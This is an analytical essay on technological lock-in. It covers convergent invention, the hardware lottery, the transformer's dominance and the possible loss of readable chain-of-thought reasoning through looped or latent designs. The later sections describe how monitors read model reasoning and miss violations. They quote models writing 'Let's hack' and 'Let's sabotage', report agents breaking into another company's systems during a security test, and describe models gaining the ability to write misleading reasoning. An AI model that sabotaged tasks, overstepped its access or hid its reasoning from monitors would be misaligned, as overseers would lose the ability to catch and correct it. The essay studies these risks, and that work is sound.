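Part of the evidence Barnett and colleagues give is that separate inventors often invent the same thing at almost the same time. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way of making aluminium in 1886. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues infer that inventions follow quickly once their prerequisites exist, and estimate that GPT-4 arrived only about two years after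 enough computing power to train it became available.

They also point to similarities between societies that developed apart. When the Spanish reached Mexico in 1519, they found irrigated farms, cities on a grid, taxes and a bureaucracy, although the two civilisations had been separate for more than 10,000 years. They draw a parallel with the camera eye, which evolved separately in vertebrates and octopuses. Several countries restricted nuclear power, but they reply that restraint is easy when coal and gas do the same job. Nuclear weapons have no such substitute, and many countries built them. They regard human cloning as a real exception so far, but say its competitive benefits would take many decades to appear.

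The essay is about whether AI will replace human labour and does not discuss lock-in, but a sceptic about lock-in can draw a good argument from its reasoning. If a different design offered a large and quick advantage, some competitor would adopt it and the rest would have to follow. On this argument, a bad design can last only where the advantage of replacing it is small or slow, so the designs that get locked in should be the ones that matter least.

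### What convergence leaves open

Evidence that people converge on a capability does not show that they converge on a design. In the 1960s, Paul Baran in the United States and Donald Davies in Britain independently proposed sending data in small packets, which supports Barnett and colleagues' argument. But that shared idea did not determine the length of an internet address, which Cerf says he chose himself. Countries that developed nuclear power at about the same time also began with different reactors: Canada used heavy water, Britain and France used graphite and gas, and the United States used light water.

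Independent inventors sometimes converge even on the details. Hall and Héroult both dissolved aluminium oxide in the same molten mineral and passed a current through it, presumably because there were few other cheap ways to make aluminium. The record of isolated societies is more mixed than the essay's examples suggest. Mesoamerican craftsmen put wheels on small figurines, but there is no good evidence that anyone there used wheeled vehicles, and the Inca governed an empire with knotted cords instead of writing. How much choice people have seems to depend on how many workable designs physics and local conditions allow.

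Barnett and colleagues' explanation of nuclear power also allows for lock-in. If people can choose between nuclear power and coal because the two do much the same job, they can also choose between two designs that do the same job. Competition puts little pressure on that second choice, and lock-in is most likely there.

Whether such variants matter depends on whom they affect. The length of internet addresses made little difference to most users, because the internet grew anyway. The choice between C and a safer language also had little effect on what a computer could do. Someone in 1975 who knew nothing about programming languages could have predicted phones, banking software and web browsers, but would have missed the cause of about 70% of their security vulnerabilities. Competition did little to remove the fault, because many of the victims had not chosen the product. The sceptic's argument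 is strong for designs that affect how useful a product is to its buyer, but weak for those that mainly affect safety.

*Why do we need social singularity?* uses path dependence against determinism. It criticises two scenarios, by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues, in which people gradually lose control of society to AI. It argues that both project present trends forward without allowing for resistance, politics or accidents of history, any of which could change the course of development. It cites railways as a precedent. An Act of Parliament settled Britain's conflict over track width in 1846, and the North's victory in the Civil War helped one width replace more than twenty others in the United States.

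The railway example supports branching, but also suggests that some branches rejoin. Most railways in the American South kept a wider track for two decades after the war. In 1886, their owners agreed on a date and, after months of preparation, moved the rails on more than 11,000 miles of line in about two days. For AI, the paper mentions the choice between releasing a model's parameters and keeping them private, and differences in training between countries. It makes a good case that such choices could send AI down different paths, but doesn't measure how different the results would be or how long the differences would last.

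### Why famous cases are a poor sample

We can't tell from these histories how common lock-in is, because people write about a design choice mainly when it causes trouble for a long time. Suppose engineers make 1,000 early choices, of which 800 turn out well and 200 turn out badly, and all but 20 of the bad ones are soon replaced. A book of famous cases would contain some of those 20 and almost none of the others. It would look much the same if all 200 bad choices had persisted. The ARPANET's 8-bit addresses were also too short, but people rarely cite them as a case of lock-in, because the operators replaced them in a day.

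There is also an opposite bias towards overlooking lock-in, because people criticise a locked-in design only if they can point to something better, and sometimes nobody has developed the alternative far enough to compare. If Rust had never appeared, most people would probably regard memory faults as unavoidable in fast software. The evidence for determinism has a similar weakness, since patent disputes make simultaneous inventions memorable, while a path that no society took leaves no record.

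A better estimate would start with a full set of design choices instead of only the known failures. For example, a historian could take every internet protocol standardised in one year and record which ones people regretted, which ones they replaced and what the replacements cost.

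## Is the transformer locked in?

Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google introduced the transformer in 2017, and nearly every frontier language model since has used some version of it. The transformer is locked in if a better design is feasible and developers stay with the transformer only because their chips, software and skills fit it. But it would also have lasted this long if it were the best design anyone has found.

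### Why it suits graphics processors

Graphics processing units (GPUs) are chips first made for video games. They do huge numbers of simple calculations at once, which makes them fast at multiplying large matrices (tables of numbers).

Before 2017, most language models were recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads a text one token at a time, updating a set of numbers called its state. Each state depends on the previous one, so a text of 4,000 tokens takes 4,000 consecutive steps, however many processors are free.

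The transformer removes this chain during training. The whole training text is available in advance, so the computer can stack the numbers for all 4,000 tokens into one matrix and multiply it by a layer's parameters in a single operation. It can also compute attention for all the tokens at once. For each token, the layer computes a query, a key and a value, compares the query with the keys of the tokens up to that point, and uses the resulting scores to take a weighted average of their values. One pass through the network produces a prediction at every position in the text.

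Memory access matters too, because a GPU can take longer to fetch parameters than to calculate with them. A transformer uses each parameter it fetches for all 4,000 tokens at once, whereas a recurrent network processing a single text uses it for only one token at each step. Training on many texts in parallel helps a recurrent network, but the steps within each text still have to happen in order.

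The drawback of attention is that it compares every token with every earlier one. Making a text 100 times longer, from 1,000 tokens to 100,000, increases the number of comparisons about 10,000 times, from about 500,000 to about 5 billion. Most rivals to the standard transformer try to reduce this computation.

### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) says an idea wins this lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are just as good. Her main example is deep learning. Most of the necessary algorithms existed by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were badly suited to matrix multiplication, and neural networks remained unfashionable until researchers began to train them on GPUs in the 2000s. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, another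 team solved the same task with two cores and four GPUs.

Capsule networks may have lost the hardware lottery. They were meant to recognise rotated objects, which earlier image-recognition networks handle poorly. Hooker reports that their unusual operations run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on accelerators designed for matrix multiplication. Nobody knows whether they would have succeeded on different chips.

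Success in the lottery is also self-reinforcing. According to Hooker, a new chip typically took two to three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop, and it made economic sense only if its intended use lasted more than three years. Chip makers therefore design for operations that are already popular. Programmers write fast code for those operations, students learn to use it, and researchers whose ideas use those operations get results sooner. Their papers then give chip makers more reason to support the same operations. An extreme example is the chip that the start-up Etched announced in 2024, which runs only transformers.

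Yazdanbakhsh (2025), in *Beyond Moore's Law*, worries that specialised accelerators may narrow the range of workable algorithms too early. But he warns that a chip made for the transformers of 2020 could soon be obsolete if later models use a different kind of attention. This risk gives chip makers a reason to keep their designs flexible. Researchers can also influence chips. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends writing algorithms for hardware that is not yet widely available, because this creates a market for it.

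Hooker's history shows that an unsuitable chip can hold back a good idea for decades, but that the idea can still succeed eventually. Neural networks were lucky that an unrelated industry paid for the chip they needed.

### Has AI research narrowed?

If the feedback between chips and research is strong, AI research should have become less varied. In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020) looked for this in 1.84 million scientific papers posted online up to August 2020. They picked out the AI papers, sorted their contents into topics with an algorithm, and measured diversity in three ways. One measure depends on how evenly the papers are spread over topics, another on how different the topics are, and the third on both.

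The first and third measures rose strongly after 2012, then stagnated from 2017. Deep learning therefore seems to have made AI research more varied at first, probably because it opened up new applications. The stagnation began in the year the transformer was introduced, but that may be a coincidence.

Papers with authors from companies covered a narrower range of topics than other papers on every measure. This gap is less certain than it looks, because when Klinger and colleagues compared individual organisations and allowed for how much each one published, the difference was more than two standard errors from zero in only five of 18 versions of the analysis. Some leading universities, including MIT and Stanford, had among the narrowest ranges of topics of any organisation.

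Newer data suggest that research across computer science has become more concentrated. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, compared the vocabulary of pairs of papers from 2015 to 2025. Computer science papers became more alike at an almost constant rate, slowing slightly after 2021, while the similarity of physics and mathematics papers hardly changed. The researchers attribute the convergence in computer science to more of the field working on deep learning and generative AI.

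This is consistent with the earlier finding that diversity within AI rose for several years. If AI's share of computer science papers grows from 20% to 60%, the chance that two randomly chosen papers are both about AI rises from 4% to 36%. The average pair therefore becomes more similar even if AI research is as varied as before.

The recent shift towards language models has been abrupt. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, counted keywords in 80,814 papers from five leading AI conferences. Fewer than 340 papers a year mentioned language models up to 2022, but 3,720 did in 2025, or 19% of that year's total. The number of papers on other subjects also nearly doubled from 2022 to 2025, from about 8,400 to about 16,100. Papers on diffusion models, best known for generating images, rose from about 128 to about 2,100, which suggests that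 researchers can still take up a new method quickly.

None of these studies counts architectures, and a paper on a rival to the transformer would probably still have "language model" among its keywords. The figures would also look the same if the field had converged on a method because it was better, so they are compatible with lock-in but are weak evidence for it.

### What has changed inside the design

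The transformer of 2026 differs a good deal from the original. Many large models now use a mixture of experts, in which a layer contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router picks a few for each token. The Chinese AI company MiniMax (2026) describes M2, a model with 229.9 billion parameters that uses only 9.8 billion per token because each layer selects 8 of its 256 experts. In a small-scale test, dividing the same number of parameters among 128 experts instead of 32 raised the score on a mathematics benchmark from 19.6 to 24.1.

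Developers have also changed the training algorithm. Most large models had used an optimizer called AdamW, but in 2025 Moonshot AI trained the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 with a version of a newer optimizer called Muon. Diffusion language models generate text differently, starting from masked or scrambled text and filling in many tokens at once over several rounds. But LLaDA, a well-known example from 2025, still uses a transformer to do this.

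Hybrids go further by replacing full attention in some layers with alternatives that need less computation, mostly of two kinds. Sliding-window layers compare each token only with recent ones. Linear-attention and state-space layers compress all the tokens so far into a fixed-size summary, much as a recurrent network does, but they can be trained in parallel. The table lists some hybrids that are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters.

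| Model | Developer and date | Cheaper layers | Their share of attention and state-space layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-Text-01 | MiniMax, January 2025 | Linear attention | 7 in 8 |
| Gemma 3 | Google, March 2025 | Sliding window | 5 in 6 |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI, August 2025 | Sliding window | 1 in 2 |
| Qwen3-Next | Alibaba, September 2025 | Linear attention | 3 in 4 |
| CWM | Meta, September 2025 | Sliding window | 3 in 4 |
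| Granite 4.0 (hybrid versions) | IBM, October 2025 | State space | 9 in 10 |
| Qwen3.5 | Alibaba, February 2026 | Linear attention | 3 in 4 |

Other leading models of 2025, including Kimi K2, kept full attention in every layer. Still, large companies have replaced most of the full-attention layers that define the transformer, so full attention throughout does not seem to be locked in. But all seven models in the table keep some full-attention layers, and all run on chips made for matrix multiplication.

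### MiniMax's return to full attention

MiniMax is an especially useful case because it tried a hybrid at scale, returned to full attention, and explained why. MiniMax-Text-01 used linear attention in most layers, but M2, released in October 2025, used full attention in all 62 layers. Haohai Sun, the head of pretraining, gave the reasons in a blog post, *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, and the company's technical report added figures the following May.

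Some of the reasons concern quality. On the standard tests of the time, the hybrid looked as good as full attention, but at a larger scale it was clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, which requires combining several facts that are far apart in a text. For M2, the team also tried hybrids with sliding windows. The table gives some of the results. The first five rows were measured after pretraining and the last three after fine-tuning.

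| Test | Full attention | Sliding-window hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| Finding the commonest words in 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Finding the commonest words in 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Translation into English with a long reference text in the prompt | 60.0 | 45.0 |
| Repairing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 54.7 | 50.2 |
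| Customer service for a shop | 62.3 | 67.5 |
| Customer service for a telephone company | 32.5 | 21.0 |

The hybrid performed well on short texts but fell behind on long ones, which matter most for a model that must carry out a long series of actions.

However, the comparison was not entirely fair to the hybrid. Sun explains that the team began training the model with full attention, then converted it to a hybrid through further pretraining. By then the network had formed the attention patterns that find distant information, and later training could hardly change them. This is the kind of path dependence within a single training run that Hebbar and Hubinger discussed. The gap in the table therefore partly reflects the late switch, and a hybrid trained from the start might do better. The multi-hop weakness in the earlier model is better evidence against hybrids, but MiniMax published no figures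 for it.

Other reasons concern immature infrastructure. In theory, linear attention needs less computation than full attention once a text exceeds a few thousand tokens, but Sun writes that many linear designs leave much of a GPU idle because they spend so long moving data to and from memory. They are also more sensitive to rounding when a computer stores numbers with fewer digits to save space. Two standard ways of making a model faster also needed more work: reusing earlier calculations when a new request begins with the same text, and having a small, quick component draft several tokens for the full model to check. Sun thought all these problems solvable. They are what Hooker would predict for a design that arrived after the software had been developed for another.

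The team also had trouble measuring quality, a problem that falls somewhere between the two. Sun reports that harder tasks require more computing power to detect a real difference between designs, and that the result can change with the training data or the optimizer. A rival design may therefore lose because the training recipe suits the transformer, or appear to win because the tests are too easy. Better chips would not remove this difficulty, although cheaper experiments would reduce it.

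So infrastructure was not the only reason MiniMax stayed with full attention. Better software would have made the hybrid cheaper to run, but the hybrid would still have scored 72 instead of 90 on the long word-finding test.

There is some theoretical support for the weakness in multi-hop reasoning. *Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026) studies a type of hybrid block in which the layers that use less compute can look up only a few items from the memory of one full-attention layer. It proves that, to answer certain questions in several steps, such a block needs capacity that grows at least as fast as the square root of the problem's size, so a problem 100 times as large needs at least 10 times the capacity. It also proposes a fix that lets a layer do several lookups in succession without raising the order of magnitude of the compute required.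 The proof does not cover every hybrid, and we won't know whether the fix works in a frontier model until someone trains one with it.

*Trouble in LA LA Land* (tscholak, 2025), by a developer of hybrids, objects that MiniMax never said efficient attention had failed, though many readers took its decision as proof of that. The company's next step supported this objection. In May 2026 its head of research and development posted a diagram of a new design called MiniMax Sparse Attention. *MiniMax Goes Sparse* (2026) reports that, according to the diagram, the design reads a prompt 9.7 times faster and writes 15.6 times faster with a million tokens of text. The company's own speed figures do not show whether quality on long tasks has survived. VentureBeat describes the design as part of the coming M3 series. MiniMax was not locked in to full attention, since it plans to leave it about seven months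 after returning to it.

### A starved rival or a fair defeat?

None of these changes would satisfy Seol (2026), who calls the present situation a "structural monoculture" in *The Giant Hippocampus* because developers now use the same repeated block for text, images and sound, while the human brain uses differently built regions for different tasks. He does not count a mixture of experts as diversity because all the experts have the same structure. He thinks the field chose the transformer because GPUs made it the easiest option, then mistook that convenience for a discovery about intelligence. He proposes combining distinct modules, such as a convolutional network for vision and a transformer for memory.

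*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) warns that researchers neglected deep learning for decades for reasons that turned out to be mistaken, and that falling diversity today could be a sign of a similar mistake.

Seol is right that the success of one design across many tasks does not prove that it is the best for each. But the structure of the brain is weak evidence about what works on a computer, since brains evolved from nerve cells, without hardware for multiplying matrices. His best engineering example is the convolutional network, which has built-in assumptions about images and needed much less data than transformers to learn to recognise them. That advantage matters less when data are plentiful. In 2023 Samuel Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained convolutional networks with about as much computation as image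 transformers and reached about the same accuracy on a standard test. If that result is typical, the two designs are about equally good at recognising images, and choosing transformers for that task was not a clear mistake.

On the opposite reading, companies have already given rivals a fair trial. They have trained hybrids at great expense, and have kept full attention in at least some layers because the models needed it. They also have a strong incentive to replace the transformer, since a design that halved the cost of running a popular model would save its developer money every day. Sceptics make the same argument about the history of technology, and it is strongest here because the developer itself would collect most of the benefit.

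Two things weaken this argument. Competitors can soon copy a published architecture. More importantly, developers have only tried alternatives at scale that suit GPUs. State-space models became serious competitors to the transformer partly because researchers reformulated them to consist mostly of matrix multiplication. Their record provides little evidence about designs that cannot be reformulated in this way.

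Developers move between full attention, hybrids and sparse attention within a year or so, and these similar designs compete largely on merit. It is not known whether current chips are preventing developers from adopting a very different design that would be better.

### What would settle it

A good test would separate the quality of a design from how well it suits the chips. Suppose a rival needs 40% fewer calculations than a transformer to reach the same quality, but runs at 30% of a chip's top speed while the transformer runs at 60%. The rival does 0.6 times the work at half the speed, so it costs 1.2 times as much. A developer who looks only at the bill will reject it, although it would cost 40% less than the transformer if the chip suited both designs equally well.

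Researchers could test for lock-in by training the transformer and a rival design from scratch on the same data, at several model sizes, and tuning the training recipe separately for each. They would record both the calculations and the money needed to reach a given score. The tests should include long, multi-step tasks, because MiniMax's hybrids failed on those. If the rival consistently needed fewer calculations but more money, the chips and software would be holding it back. If it needed more calculations at every size and the gap did not close, it would be the worse design. If it needed less of both and developers still ignored it for several years, the cause would have to be something else, such as habit or a shortage of people with the right skills.

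Even the first result would not establish lock-in, because a large developer might pay for a new chip. A developer with a computing bill of $1 billion a year would save $400 million annually by switching to the rival in the example. A chip programme costing $800 million, ten times the top of Hooker's range, would pay for itself in two years. A small laboratory could not afford that, but a frontier developer could, if it was confident of the saving.

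The difficult part is becoming confident that a new design is better. The researchers can count its calculations on existing chips, so they don't need the new chip to test it. But the test would be slow, and MiniMax's experience suggests that tests on small models can give the wrong result. The most plausible form of lock-in is therefore that nobody thinks a large test of an unlikely idea is worth paying for, rather than that everybody knows of a better design but can't afford to adopt it.

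### Inefficiency and danger

The case against the transformer is mostly that it wastes computing power, not that it is dangerous. Klinger and colleagues criticise deep learning more broadly for its unreliability in new situations, environmental impact and unfair treatment of minorities, and Sublime (2025), in *The AI Race*, argues that neural networks are a poor basis for artificial general intelligence. Switching to a state-space hybrid would not answer these objections, because they apply to deep learning or neural networks in general.

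Replacing the transformer could even make models harder to oversee. Developers have good reason to look for cheaper designs, and some of these would make latent reasoning easier, meaning long reasoning in a model's internal numbers that never passes through readable text. Developers would notice the savings at once, but might not notice for some time that oversight had become harder.

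## Readable reasoning as a design feature that could be lost

Frontier models write out their longer reasoning in words that people can read. This feature is a by-product of how a transformer computes, and nobody added it as a safeguard.

### Why long reasoning passes through text

A transformer computes each token by passing numbers up through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer can use results only from lower layers, for the present token and for earlier ones. In a 60-layer model, the longest chain of steps that each depend on the one before is therefore about 60 layers long, however long the prompt is. After the top layer, the model selects one token, which is added to the text and fed back in at the bottom. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a paper by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out that this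 is the only route from late layers back to early ones.

A problem with 600 consecutive steps, each taking one layer, needs at least ten trips through this stack, so the model has to write at least nine tokens before the last trip. Pretraining teaches it to predict text that people wrote, so it usually gives words their normal meanings, though in principle it could use them as a private code. On hard enough tasks, then, a transformer has to write down some of its reasoning, and people can normally understand what it writes. Korbak and colleagues call this combination the externalised reasoning property.

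Overseers can read only some of a model's reasoning. A model can do easy tasks, including some harmful ones, without writing out any reasoning. Even on a hard task, the written part may leave out the reasoning that matters most to an overseer. Models also often write out reasoning they could have done silently. This habit helps overseers, but later training could weaken it.

### The information argument

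The usual argument for dropping text is that it discards information. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, selecting one conveys log₂ 100,000, or about 17 bits. The internal state behind that selection might be 8,192 numbers of 16 bits each, or about 131,000 bits, nearly 8,000 times as much. Feeding those numbers straight back into the model would keep all of that information.

This comparison overstates the loss. It measures how much the internal numbers could hold, and nobody knows how much of that is useful for the next step. The model also keeps most of its internal work, because attention gives it access to the keys and values that each layer computed for earlier tokens. Only the results of the late layers cannot get back to the early ones. Text therefore limits how many steps a model can take in a row more than how much information it can retain. Selecting a definite word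 may help, because it rounds off small errors that could otherwise build up over hundreds of steps.

### Two designs for reasoning without words

In December 2024, Shibo Hao and colleagues, most of them at Meta, introduced Coconut ("chain of continuous thought"). While reasoning, a Coconut model feeds the numbers from its last layer, called a latent state, back in as the next input instead of choosing a token. The team trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to solve problems with written steps, then replaced those steps with latent ones a few at a time. The table compares the result with ordinary written reasoning. A "step" is either a token or a latent state.

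| Test | Written reasoning | Coconut |
|---|---|---|
| Primary-school mathematics | 42.9% correct, 25 steps | 34.1% correct, 8 steps |
| Simple logic | 98.8% correct, 93 steps | 99.8% correct, 9 steps |
| Logic that requires searching among many paths | 77.5% correct, 49 steps | 97.0% correct, 14 steps |

Coconut used far fewer steps and did much better on the search problems, apparently because one latent state can represent several possible next moves at once. But it was clearly worse at mathematics.

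In February 2025, Jonas Geiping and colleagues took a different approach, using a model that can repeat some of its layers many times before it selects each token. It has two layers at the bottom, two at the top and a block of four in the middle that repeats. The model stores only eight layers, but with 32 loops it applies 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132. The team trained a version with 3.5 billion parameters on 800 billion tokens. It solved almost no primary-school mathematics problems with one loop and roughly 40% with 32. This design, called recurrent depth or a looped transformer, still writes text, but it can do more computation between tokens that doesn't appear in the text.

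Both were research models, far behind the leading systems of their day. Others have since extended the idea. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, lists "abstract" chains of thought, made of invented tokens with no human meaning, and a 2026 design called the full-bandwidth transformer, which can pass its hidden state along throughout a long text. DiffusionGemma, a text-diffusion model from Google DeepMind, also carries hidden numbers from one round of editing to the next.

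### What readable reasoning is worth

Models that cheat on a task often announce it in their reasoning. Korbak and colleagues quote phrases such as "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage". In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a security test broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, said that the agents' chains of thought gave investigators one of their few ways to work out what had happened, according to Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*

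The 2025 paper asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding what to train and release, including whether to go ahead with a new architecture whose reasoning nobody can read. It accepted, however, that a developer might reasonably use a method that made models much better behaved but slightly harder to monitor.

Some evidence suggests that readable reasoning can mislead a monitor. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which one OpenAI model checked records of another's violations. It missed 19% of the violations when given only the actions, and 51% when also given the full chain of thought. The number of records is unknown, and models from the same family may share blind spots, so the result may not be typical. In OpenAI's own, broader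 tests, monitors given the reasoning did substantially better than those given only the actions.

### GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique that improved OpenAI's next model would also make the model reveal less of its thinking. Kahn describes the technique as looping within part of the network, and says it can make models considerably cheaper to run. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who wrote that this, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Several other experts worried less about Astra itself than about rivals copying the technique and taking it further.

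OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited the looping so that the reasoning would stay legible. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expected monitoring to become harder anyway, for reasons that do not depend on architecture. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that he had also co-written the 2025 paper. OpenAI has still not categorically confirmed the looped design, according to Davies and Bearman (2026) in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*.

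The decline in monitorability is better documented than its cause. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists it among the seven most important facts about the safety of the launch, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls it "substantial". In the tests behind this judgment, one model does a task and a second, the monitor, answers a question about the first model's behaviour, such as whether a hint in the prompt influenced its answer. The monitor sees only the written reasoning, only the actions and outputs, or both. Its score depends on how often it flags cases where the behaviour occurred and how often it clears cases where it didn't. If the score is the product of these two rates, a monitor that flags 80% of the former and clears 90% of the latter scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero.

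Monitors that read only the reasoning did worse with Astra than with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths of reasoning. OpenAI attributes most of this to Astra writing less, and sometimes nothing. The gap mostly closed when Astra wrote more, but it remained in two of the tests. Monitors that saw only actions did better with Astra than with Sol, though OpenAI attributes part of that gain to quirks of the tests. Monitors that saw everything generally did worse with Astra than with Sol.

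Astra can also handle much longer tasks without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI cites AISI tests suggesting that the length of these tasks may have grown about tenfold. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that, without a chain of thought, Astra succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person 15 to 40 minutes. It calls this estimate rough because its benchmark has too few long tasks for a model this capable.

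The ability to adjust written reasoning on request, which OpenAI calls controllability, changed even faster. A model with this ability could also write misleading reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI was reassured that models lacked it, in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. By September, Astra followed instructions to adjust its reasoning in 60.9% of cases when the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*.

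OpenAI is "quite confident" that architecture does not explain the rise in controllability, but looping may still explain part of the rise in silent ability. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought. Getting better at predicting text, which developers aim for in every pretraining run, also improves it. The study predicts that models will become harder to monitor as they become more capable.

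Pachocki therefore seems right that some readability would have been lost even without looping, and evidence from other developers' models supports this. Google DeepMind has described its Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than past models, though still legible. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. But if general progress is already making reasoning less readable, developers have less readability left to give up for efficiency.

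OpenAI released Astra because, in its other tests, the model was more likely than Sol to respect security and safety restrictions. The company has promised not to accept a further decline in monitoring "beyond a limit", which it did not specify, unless it finds new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations.

### Is written reasoning a stable optimum?

Latent reasoning is the clearest current example of a short-term gain that could remove a safety property. The developer keeps the savings, while other people could suffer much of the harm from a missed warning. In *Altman's Opaque AI Is creating a new security dilemma*, Olson argues that OpenAI has already chosen the commercial advantage. But developers will move away from written reasoning only if the alternative works, and several factors favour text.

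Training data favours reasoning in language because almost everything a model learns from, including worked solutions and the output of older models, is in language or code. No comparable store of latent thoughts exists. A design like Coconut also loses the parallel training that made the transformer successful. Deeper computation takes longer per training example, and developers rarely let a run last more than about six months, so a slower model is trained on less data. Researchers have struggled for thirty years to train networks with long chains of recurrence. Developers also benefit from visible reasoning because it helps their staff see why a model failed and helps customers correct their instructions.

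One argument for a transition is that a model able to reason both in text and in its internal states could use text whenever text worked better, so in principle it loses nothing. Losing parallel training also matters less as developers devote a growing share of computing power to post-training, where the model already has to produce its answers one token at a time. The two research designs also avoid some of the earlier difficulties. Hao's team converted an ordinary model after pretraining, and Geiping's team corrected only the last few loops at each training step, which saves memory and keeps training stable.

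The arguments for text are good reasons to doubt a sudden move to a design like Coconut, because a developer would have to give up efficient training before seeing any benefit. They are much weaker reasons to doubt a move to looping. A looped transformer can process all the tokens of a training text in parallel, learns from ordinary data and still writes out its reasoning. A developer can begin with two loops and add more in the next model if the scores improve. Written reasoning may therefore be a local optimum when the alternative is Coconut, but looping may still let developers move away from it through a series of small improvements.

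How far this path goes is uncertain. Every loop takes time and computing power, and the benefit may level off after a few. A model with two or three loops might remain about as readable as a conventional model with more layers. The danger is that each step looks small compared with the one before, so readable reasoning could disappear without any single release seeming to cause it.

### Could developers go back?

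Looped models run on the same kind of chips as other transformers, so a developer could replace one in a single training run, as MiniMax did with its linear-attention hybrid. But MiniMax gave up a design that performed worse, while a developer returning to readable reasoning might have to accept worse performance or higher costs.

Suppose, with invented figures, that latent reasoning saves a developer $100 million a year and that training a readable replacement costs $50 million. Keeping its reasoning readable from the start would mean giving up those savings, while returning to readable reasoning after a switch would mean giving them up and paying the $50 million too. Most of the cost of returning would have existed before the switch, so the latent design would persist mainly because it was profitable, which is closer to the Darwinian argument than to ordinary lock-in.

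Returning to readable reasoning would be possible at first, but other effects would make it less attractive over time. Customers would design products around the lower price and faster answers. Engineers would stop maintaining the tools that read chains of thought, and a model that reasons silently would leave no written reasoning for its successors to learn from. Redwood Research adds that a readable model trained on the output of a latent one could inherit some of its dangers, and suggests that companies disclose when they train models this way.

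Developers can also regain some readability without changing the architecture. Earlier OpenAI research, summarised by Inc. Russia, found that a smaller model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a larger one with a short chain. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computing power. This works only as long as the smaller model still solves the problem by writing out a long chain of thought.

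### Opaque serial depth

A developer or regulator who wanted to stop a gradual loss of readable reasoning would need a way to measure it. In March 2026, Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed one such measure, opaque serial depth. It is the length of the longest chain of operations a model can carry out without passing through something people can interpret, such as text.

Depth is the number of steps that must happen in sequence, which differs from the total amount of work. Adding eight numbers always takes seven additions. One person adding them one at a time needs seven steps, but a group can do it in three by adding four pairs at once, then two pairs of results, then the last two, so the depth is three, or log₂ 8. For the same reason, making a network wider adds a lot of work but very little depth.

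Redwood Research gives an approximate formula for a standard transformer, in which the width is the count of numbers the network holds for each token:

depth = layers × (4 × log₂ width + log₂ text length + 17)

The logarithms are rounded up. For a model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens, the bracket is 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86, which gives a depth of 5,160. The table shows how the depth changes with the design.

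| Design | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| The model above, however much reasoning it writes | 5,160 |
| The same model with a text eight times as long | 5,340 |
| The whole stack run twice for each token | 10,320 |
| Coconut-style reasoning for 1,000 latent steps | 5,160,000 |

Written reasoning does not change a model's depth, because the count restarts at every readable token. Redwood Research found no open-weight model with written reasoning whose depth was above 17,000, and would be surprised if any secret one had more than twice that. Depth has grown so slowly that even doubling it with loops would equal years of ordinary growth.

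The hybrid designs that replaced most full attention in some recent models raise the figure only moderately. They pass a hidden summary from token to token, but a mathematically equivalent calculation takes far fewer consecutive steps. A hybrid may still be somewhat harder to monitor, and Redwood Research considers the higher depth of one such model, Kimi K3, mildly concerning.

The main advantage of the measure is that a developer can calculate it before training, when the design is still easier to change. But it cannot replace direct tests of monitorability, because it shows how much silent reasoning a design permits, not how much a trained model does. It still counts a chain of thought as text even if training has turned it into gibberish. It can also miss agents that exchange hidden numbers, and it gives DeepSeek-V4-Pro a high score that Redwood Research attributes to a flaw in the definition.

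### What developers could disclose

In its *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (September 2026), Redwood Research asked companies to report the opaque serial depth of their models, or equivalent information, with outside verification. It also asked them to share their evidence on monitorability and let independent experts examine it, perhaps every six months, and to publish a policy on how they weigh performance against monitorability when they choose an architecture.

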